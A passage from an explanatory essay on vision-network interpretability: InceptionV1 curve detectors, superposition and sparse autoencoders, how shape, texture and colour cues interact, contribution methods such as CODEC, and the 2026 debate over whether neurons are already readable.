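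The weights suggest how curve detectors work. Simpler curve detectors in the previous layer excite a curve detector when they have a similar orientation and lie along its arc, and inhibit it when they have the opposite orientation. In the next layer, the curve detectors contribute to neurons for circles, spirals and other curved forms.

Finally, the researchers wrote a short program that set the weights of hundreds of artificial neurons across five layers, ending in curve detectors. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that these detectors respond much like the trained ones across a range of orientations and radii. This is strong evidence that the researchers understood the main mechanism. But the hand-built detectors handled varied colours and textures less well than the trained ones, so the reconstruction explains the response to simple curves better than the trained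 neurons' insensitivity to other cues.

### More than texture

Olah and colleagues offer these neurons as evidence against the view that networks detect only texture. They acknowledge that many texture studies make more careful claims, but say the strong version is common. They suggest part of the problem is the lack of a clear way to distinguish "a texture detector highly correlated with an object" from an object detector.

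Curve detectors are good evidence that the network detects local shape, and some later neurons also depend on how parts are arranged. One neuron responds to cars when windows appear above wheels. The network also has separate neurons for dog heads facing left and right, and the two groups inhibit each other over several layers. Neurons that respond to a head with a neck do so only when the head is on the correct side. A later neuron combines the two groups and responds to dog heads facing either way.

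InceptionV1 learned separate left and right versions of the detector, which is hard to explain if it has only texture detectors. A single neuron responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout would have been simpler, and a BagNet has to combine evidence from distant patches in roughly that way.

But this evidence mostly shows what the network encodes. A network can contain curve and dog-head detectors and still follow texture when the cues conflict, as GoogLeNet usually did. When Olah removed the detector for right-facing heads, the network made mistakes, which comes closer to showing that it relies on the detector, but the talk gives no error rates. A head is only part of a dog, so the circuits fit Farahat and colleagues' conclusion that CNNs combine small features into medium-sized ones, but they don't show how much InceptionV1 uses the shape of a whole object.

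### Neurons and weights without an explanation

By the time of his talk, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons quite well, including around 80% of those in early vision. If he meant the first five layers, which contain 1,056 neurons, the team understood about 845 of those and about 2,155 (24%) of the other 8,944. He added that "no human being understands any non-trivial neural network".

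Even in the early layers, the categories are partly a matter of judgement. The researchers sorted neurons into families by hand, and describe some families as convenient groupings rather than real divisions in the network. They studied a few neurons for months and others for only minutes. Some neurons in the fifth layer seemed to be partway to detecting animal parts but also responded to many other things, so no simple label fitted them.

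The weights have a similar problem. Each neuron has a few large incoming weights and many small ones, and the researchers left most of the small ones unexamined because there were too many. Voss and colleagues say they don't know how much of the explanation lies in the small weights. A hundred of them could together matter more than one large weight, so a diagram of the strongest connections may omit part of what a neuron does.

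Polysemantic neurons were a more serious obstacle. One neuron in a late layer responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualisation produces whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately, which suggests that the neuron isn't responding to a subtle property they share. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them could stand for 25 different relations.

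Olah and colleagues thought InceptionV1 might have polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, because sharing neurons reduces the number it needs. They found a neuron that responded to cars, but the next layer spread the car signal across several neurons that mainly responded to dogs. They called this superposition. Later layers could still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appeared together. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata later rejected this explanation.

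### The missing curve detectors

If a feature can be spread over several neurons, examining neurons one at a time may miss it. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, searched for such features in the first five layers with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that describes a layer's activations as a sum of a few features:

x ≈ b + f(1) × d(1) + f(2) × d(2) + … + f(n) × d(n)

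Here x is the list of activations at one position in the image, b is a constant, d(i) is the combination of neurons that represents feature i, and f(i) is how active that feature is. There can be more features than neurons, and Gorton allowed eight times as many in the fourth and fifth layers. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing x accurately but penalises the total activity of the features, so it tends to use only a few at a time.

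In an invented example, two neurons respond to curves in different orientations, and a curve oriented between the two gives activations of 3 and 4. With b = 0, the autoencoder could represent these activations in two ways.

| Features used | Calculation | Total activity |
|---|---|---|
| one for each neuron | 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) | 7 |
| one for the orientation in between | 5 × (0.6, 0.8) | 5 |

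Both reproduce the activations exactly, but the second has a smaller penalty. If such curves are common, the autoencoder will tend to learn a separate feature for them, even though no single neuron represents that orientation.

The ten original curve detectors left gaps between some orientations. Gorton used the same kind of drawn curves as the Circuits researchers and found features that closely matched the known neurons, along with others that filled several of the gaps. The autoencoders also separated some mixed neurons. They split one second-layer neuron, which the Circuits researchers could not categorise, into features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and edges.

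*High-Low Frequency Detectors* lists a neuron in the fifth layer as an object-boundary detector, but Gorton says it prefers boundaries with fur on one side. The autoencoder split it into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur, both with the same orientation. A neuron labelled a "boundary detector" can therefore also prefer a particular texture.

Gorton calls the work a very early report and presents selected examples, so we can't tell how many of the features are equally clear. The results also depend on the strength of the penalty. One neuron responded to curves in two very different orientations, and the autoencoder split it into a feature for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. With a stronger penalty, the third feature became weaker and the other two stronger. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder. This is plausible, but the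 toy example shows that the penalty can also favour a new feature merely because two neurons are often active together. We could find out whether InceptionV1 uses the missing curve features by testing whether later neurons respond to them and whether removing them changes the network's answers.

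## How partial studies fit with an account of the whole model

When researchers turn photographs grey and a network's accuracy falls, they know the change caused the fall, and anyone with the same network and photographs can check the result. But they don't learn which neurons carried the colour information or what the later layers did with it. A circuit study can explain how a set of weights detects curves, but not how many of the network's labels would change if those detectors stopped working. This is the argument for treating the two kinds of study as complementary.

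An account of the whole model should predict the results of partial studies. Given the weights and a photograph of a goldfinch, it should predict which label the network would choose for a grey copy and which neurons would cause any change of label. An account that can't do this is incomplete, even if it includes a sensible description of every neuron.

Two findings about the same network complement each other only when one rules out some of the possible explanations for the other. For example, a network may lose 10 points of accuracy when its input images are converted to greyscale, and one of its neurons may respond to red mushrooms, without either fact explaining the other.

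### Curve detectors in a network that follows texture

GoogLeNet is a good test case because it has curve detectors yet mostly followed texture on the pictures with conflicting cues. A network can encode a cue without preferring it, so the two findings are compatible, but they don't explain why GoogLeNet gave less weight to the curves of a cat's outline than to the elephant skin.

At least three explanations are possible, and they lead to different predictions about what the curve detectors do when the network processes the image of the cat with elephant skin.

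| Explanation | Curve detectors' response | Effect of switching them off |
|---|---|---|
| style transfer damaged the cat's contours | weaker than on the original photograph | little change in either score |
| later layers give more weight to texture | about as strong as on the original | "cat" score falls, answer stays "elephant" |
| the texture itself contains curves | strong, but away from the cat's outline | "elephant" score falls |

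Existing methods can test these predictions, and different explanations may be right for different pictures. The test needs both the studies with conflicting pictures, which revealed the preference to be explained, and the circuit work, which identifies the neurons to measure.

However, the two teams may not have studied the same trained weights. GoogLeNet and InceptionV1 are two names for the same architecture, and several separately trained copies are publicly available. Such copies can differ considerably, as two AlexNets did in their shape bias scores. The GoogLeNet that mostly chose texture probably has curve detectors too, since similar early features appear in many networks, but its later layers may not use them in the same way. Researchers would have to both measure the preference and trace the circuit in the same copy.

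### When the effects of cues don't add up

A more general objection is that cues interact. If they do, we can't explain the network by measuring the effects of colour, texture and shape separately and adding them up.

Suppose a classifier scores pictures for "tabby cat" using the outline and the fur. Let o be 1 if the outline is present and 0 if it is missing, and let f be defined the same way for the fur. The table compares three scoring rules that each give an ordinary photograph 5 points.

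| Rule | Score | Loss without outline | Loss without fur | Loss without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cues add up | 2o + 3f | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| either is enough | 5 × (o + f − o × f) | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| both are needed | 5 × o × f | 5 | 5 | 5 |

We can measure the interaction by comparing the separate losses with the joint loss:

interaction = loss without outline + loss without fur − loss without both

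It is 0 for the first rule, −5 for the second and +5 for the third. Someone who removed only one cue at a time would conclude that the second classifier used neither cue, although its decisions depend entirely on those two cues.

Accuracy can suggest that cues interact even when their scores only add up. Suppose "grey fox" always scores 1. Under the first rule, a tabby scores 3 without its outline and 2 without its fur, so it keeps the right label in both cases. With neither cue, it scores 0 and is labelled a fox. This classifier has the same accuracy as one for which either cue is enough, so researchers need to record the scores as well as the labels.

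Real networks can combine cues so that their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Brendel and Bethge found that hiding parts of a picture that are far apart had nearly additive effects in VGG-16 but not in deeper networks. In InceptionV1, colour contrast helps activate line detectors, so removing colour also weakens some evidence about shape.

Testing every combination of cues is a partial remedy. Four cues, each either present or weakened, give 16 versions of each picture, which is feasible to test. Burgert and colleagues did part of this when they weakened two cues at a time. The objection rules out building an account of the whole model by adding up separate effects, but the separate results still matter because any account of the whole model has to predict them.

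### A classifier assembled from three cues

Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition*, avoided the problem of untangling the cues in a finished network by building a classifier that keeps them apart. Software first cuts the object out of the photograph. Three ResNet-18s then receive different versions of it:

- for shape, a map of the object's estimated depth, which also shows its outline
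- for texture, four greyscale patches from inside the object
- for colour, a copy with its phase scrambled, which destroys the layout

Each network learns to name the object from its own version. The researchers then freeze all three and train two more layers to combine their outputs.

The researchers tested the system on three groups of ImageNet classes, chosen because shape, texture or colour seemed to be the best guide to identifying them. They also showed the altered pictures to 109 people. The table gives accuracy with one cue at a time.

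| Classes chosen for | Networks: shape | texture | colour | People: shape | texture | colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shape (12 classes) | 90% | 84% | 71% | 90.0% | 49.0% | 16.8% |
| texture (14 classes) | 64% | 81% | 65% | 33.1% | 40.0% | 11.1% |
| colour (17 classes) | 70% | 73% | 82% | 32.3% | 19.7% | 46.5% |

The best cue in each row is the same for networks and people. Ge and colleagues call the two sets of results quite similar, but people did far worse on everything except the shape pictures in the first row. This isn't surprising, since the networks had about 800 training pictures per class and people saw two examples.

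The cues overlap heavily. In the first row, the shape and texture networks must both have been right on at least 74% of the pictures, because 90 + 84 − 100 = 74. When Ge and colleagues combined all three cues, accuracy came close to that of an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on the cut-out objects.

They also estimated how much each cue contributed to the combined decision by multiplying each network's output by its effect on the probability of the chosen class. For the texture classes, texture contributed 65% and colour 30%, leaving 5% for shape. But the shape network alone was right 64% of the time on these classes, so a cue can evidently be informative and still contribute little when other cues provide the same information.

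The design doesn't fully separate colour from texture. Phase scrambling keeps the strength of each wave in the picture, which carries information about texture as well as colour. Lucieri and colleagues found that networks could classify half of the Imagenette pictures from this kind of information. Ge and colleagues also tried plain colour histograms, which contain no texture, and got worse results.

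A larger limitation is that this account describes a classifier built to be easy to divide, while an ordinary ResNet can mix colour with shape from its first layer. The experiment shows that three separate cues contain most of the information needed for these tasks, but an ordinary network may use that information differently.

### From what a neuron detects to what it contributes

To explain an ordinary network, we need to know how much its neurons affect the answer as well as what they detect. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, developed a method for this, which they call CODEC. The simplest measure of a neuron's contribution is

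contribution = activation × gradient

where the gradient is how much a class score would rise for each extra unit of activation. For example, suppose that on the cat with elephant skin a curve detector has an activation of 6 and a skin detector an activation of 3. If each unit of curve adds 0.2 to "cat" and each unit of skin adds 1.5 to "elephant", the contributions are 1.2 and 4.5. The curve detector is twice as active but counts for about a quarter as much. This is one way in which GoogLeNet could detect a cat's curves and still answer "elephant".

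A single gradient can be erratic, so Melander and colleagues mostly used Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient over several steps from a baseline to the actual input. They used it to measure how much each channel (each filter's activation map) in ResNet-50 contributed to the highest class score for each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. They then used a sparse autoencoder to find groups of channels that tended to contribute together.

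Contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were, and more so in deeper layers. Many neurons therefore respond to something in a picture without having much effect on the label. Some of the groups were recognisable. Two of those most closely linked to violins picked out things such as shiny wood and hands, much as BagNets had used fingers as evidence for a tench.

The researchers tested whether the groups matter by switching channels off. Removing 2% of channels, chosen from the two groups most closely linked to black widow spiders, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and hardly affected others. Keeping only the selected channels produced a network that could still recognise black widows but little else. Across all 1,000 classes, groups based on contributions were better than groups based on activations at identifying the channels needed to recognise each class.

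These tests are important because contributions alone can't show how cues interact. Integrated Gradients always divides up the whole score, so the contributions add up to that score even when the cues' separate effects don't. In the invented example, it gives outline and fur 2.5 points each, whether either cue is enough or both are needed. Together, the two tests can distinguish these rules, because switching off one cue changes the score only when both are needed, and keeping just one preserves the score only when either is enough.

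The groups also cover only positive contributions. To explain why a network rejects "cat", we would want to know whether elephant skin counts against cats as well as for elephants. Still, of the methods described here, CODEC comes closest to measuring how much each component contributes to the decision, which circuit studies usually don't do. Applying it to colour photographs and their greyscale copies would show which contributions disappear when removing colour lowers accuracy.

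### One framework for three kinds of explanation

Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, try to connect explanations of single predictions, of what a network encodes across many pictures, and of how its layers work together. They call these "complementary questions" and use the same basic unit for all three. The unit is the list of all activations at one position in a layer, paired with a map of the pixels that produced them.

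For single predictions, they trace each list back through the layers. If v is the list at one position and c(i) is the part that comes from position i in the previous layer, then the share of position i is

share(i) = c(i) · v / ‖v‖²

Suppose v is (3, 4), the sum of (3, 1) from one position and (0, 3) from another. Their shares of v are 13/25 = 0.52 and 12/25 = 0.48. Repeating this calculation back to the input produces a map of how much each pixel contributed to the network's answer. On 752 ImageNet pictures, the most important pixel in ResNet50's maps lay on the object 95.3% of the time, compared with 94.6% for Grad-CAM, a standard method.

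To study the network as a whole, the researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features in CLIP, then traced each feature to the pixels that activated it. Tracing matters in transformers because a feature can be active far from the pixels that triggered it. One feature seemed to respond in arbitrary places, but tracing it led to three round objects in one picture, two dogs and a person in another, and a ball with the number 3 on it. The feature apparently stands for "three", which isn't a colour, a texture or a shape.

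The last part is a graph that links features in one layer to the features they influence in a later layer. Kim, Han and Kwak report that it shows the main routes behind correct answers, mistakes and adversarial errors. Researchers could in principle use such a graph to predict the results of cue experiments. If routes through colour features contributed 3 points to the "goldfinch" score, converting the image to greyscale should lower the score by roughly 3 points, unless other features make up for the loss.

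So far the framework provides more of a shared vocabulary than an account of the whole model. The researchers tested the pixel maps on ResNet50 and VGG16 but the feature explanations on CLIP, so good results in both tests don't fully explain either kind of network. Someone also has to decide which features count as colour, texture or shape before using the graph to draw conclusions about those cues.

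### Neurons or learned dictionaries

Both of these frameworks work with combinations of neurons, which makes sense if combinations are easier to understand than single neurons. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with 481 people.

Each participant saw nine pictures that strongly activated a neuron and nine that barely did, then chose which of two new pictures belonged with the first nine. Another group did the same task with elements of a learned dictionary. Each element can combine many neurons, as a sparse autoencoder's features can. For each neuron, the researchers learned ten elements from the 300 pictures that activated it most and used the element that was most often the strongest.

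The task had an unintended shortcut. If all the weakly activating pictures show monkeys, people can pick the new picture that has no monkey without working out what the neuron responds to. In the second and third experiments, the researchers therefore matched the subject matter of the two sets of pictures as closely as they could.

Guessing alone would give a score of 50%. If people either saw the pattern or guessed, a score of 76.2% means they saw it in about 52% of trials, since 52 + 48/2 = 76. The last two columns of the table give figures corrected this way.

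| Experiment | Neurons | Dictionary | Pattern seen: neurons | Pattern seen: dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, subjects not matched | 78.8% | 83.5% | 58% | 67% |
| ResNet50, subjects matched | 76.2% | 85.1% | 52% | 70% |
| VGG16, subjects matched | 77.1% | 81.5% | 54% | 63% |

Dictionary elements were easier to recognise than neurons in every experiment, particularly in deeper layers, and were at least as important to the networks' class scores. The choice of unit also affects which network seems easier to understand. ResNet50 and VGG16 seem about equally easy when people look at neurons, but ResNet50 seems easier when they look at dictionary elements.

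This is good evidence that dictionaries make patterns easier to recognise, but weaker evidence that they explain the network better. If a neuron responds to cat faces and car fronts, an element that covers only the cat faces is easier to recognise because it leaves out the cars, but an explanation of the network still has to account for them. Colin and colleagues also tested only two networks, and they doubt that matching the subjects removed the shortcut completely.

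### Are neurons already readable?

In October 2026 Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in an essay that researchers had given up on neurons too soon and that the standard examples of superposition were misreadings. Cammarata presents the argument as an informal working hypothesis.

One example is the neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars. Gao Yunyi (2026) reports in the Chinese news article *推翻一切！* ("Overturning everything!") that Cammarata's team now thinks the neuron detects V shapes. It responds to pointed fox faces, flames, the fronts of cars and V-shaped jets of water from fireboats. Round things such as balls and wheels push its sum below zero before ReLU. The team attributes the earlier reading to feature visualisation, which tended to add whiskers and fur because ImageNet contains so many cats and dogs.

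*Zoom In* also described a group of "dog neurons" that seemed to contain a hidden car signal. The team now thinks these neurons respond to symmetrical objects facing the camera, whether dogs or cars. Cammarata adds that no later neuron reads out the combination that supposedly held the car signal.

The V-shape explanation is plausible, but it also has to account for the neuron's response to cat legs. An experimenter could test the explanation directly by measuring the neuron's response to plain V shapes drawn at different angles, as the Circuits researchers did with curves.

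Cammarata accepts that the last layer of the original InceptionV1 had almost no readable neurons, and blames this mainly on the network's architecture. After changes of the kind that help deep layers learn, with the same training data and model size, 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. In smaller versions, a single neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds.

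In a harsher test that Gao describes, the team cut the fifth layer, which contains the curve detectors, from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network again. If a shortage of neurons causes superposition, each of those ten should have responded to a mix of unrelated features. Instead, all ten were interpretable but less specific. One responded to curves and rings, replacing ten separate curve detectors.

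This is evidence that a network short of neurons can merge related features instead of mixing unrelated ones. To judge how strong the evidence is, we would need to know what the small network could no longer do, because a network that dropped most of its features would also have neurons that don't mix unrelated features.

Cammarata's results conflict with those of Colin and colleagues less than they first seem to. Colin's participants looked at older networks and saw only natural pictures, while Cammarata's most impressive figures come from retrained networks and better tools. The two studies also use different standards for "readable". Giving people Colin's task with neurons from the improved InceptionV1 would allow a fair comparison.

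### How other researchers replied

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises several replies to the post gathered by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the post little more than a hunch and thought it made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thought it gave the public an unrealistic idea of the field, and estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. He also objected that it stretches the meaning of "readable" too far, according to *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (IBTimes UK, 2026).

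Potts's description seems too harsh for the vision results, which other researchers can check by retraining the networks. Hilton's figure is for much larger models, so it could be right even if every neuron in the improved InceptionV1 were readable. Nanda's objection matters more here. A description such as "V shapes" can be accurate without showing when the neuron changes the model's answer. Cammarata accepts that some people have taken the claims too far and that we don't yet know how much combinations of neurons matter.

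Later work on language models partly supports the essay, but also shows why describing what activates a neuron isn't enough. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron added the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of what activated the neuron didn't mention the name. We don't know whether the 1% figure holds for vision networks, but CODEC makes the same distinction between activation and contribution.

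### Categories the network may not share

Even a complete list of readable neurons might not fit the headings of colour, texture and shape. Cammarata thinks neurons often develop by what the essay calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect new things by building on what it already detects. In an example that Gao reports, a neuron first detects yellow rapeseed flowers, then also other yellow things, round things, dogs in fields of flowers and finally broccoli. Each step makes sense, but the result is neither a colour neuron nor a shape neuron.

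This objection barely affects the measurements themselves. Greyscale conversion is a fixed calculation, so the fall in accuracy is a fact about the network whether or not it contains anything we would call a colour detector. The objection matters more when researchers use a human category to group different interventions. Shuffling pieces of a picture and bending it both count as weakening shape, yet ResNet-50 performs far better on bent pictures than on shuffled ones. The two interventions may disturb different features inside the network and share only the label we give them.

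Researchers could check this by recording how much each neuron contributes to the correct class before and after every intervention. Here is an invented example with three neurons.

| Neuron | Original | Shuffled | Bent | Blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal's head | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| smooth curve | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| fur | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Shuffling mostly removes the head's contribution, while bending removes the curve's. In this network, "reliance on shape" would combine two different things, and any single measure of it would depend on which intervention the researchers chose. If shuffling and bending instead reduced the same contributions in most real neurons, the human category of shape would describe those neurons well.

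The same measurements could test an account of the whole model. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that a theory's power lies in predicting what happens in new situations rather than explaining familiar ones. That comment was about language models, but cue experiments supply new situations for vision networks. Researchers who think they understand the improved InceptionV1 could publish their predictions for grey, shuffled, bent and conflicting pictures before testing the network on them. Average accuracy would be fairly easy to predict, but without understanding how the network works, it would be much harder to predict which goldfinch pictures keep their label in greyscale and which neurons are responsible.
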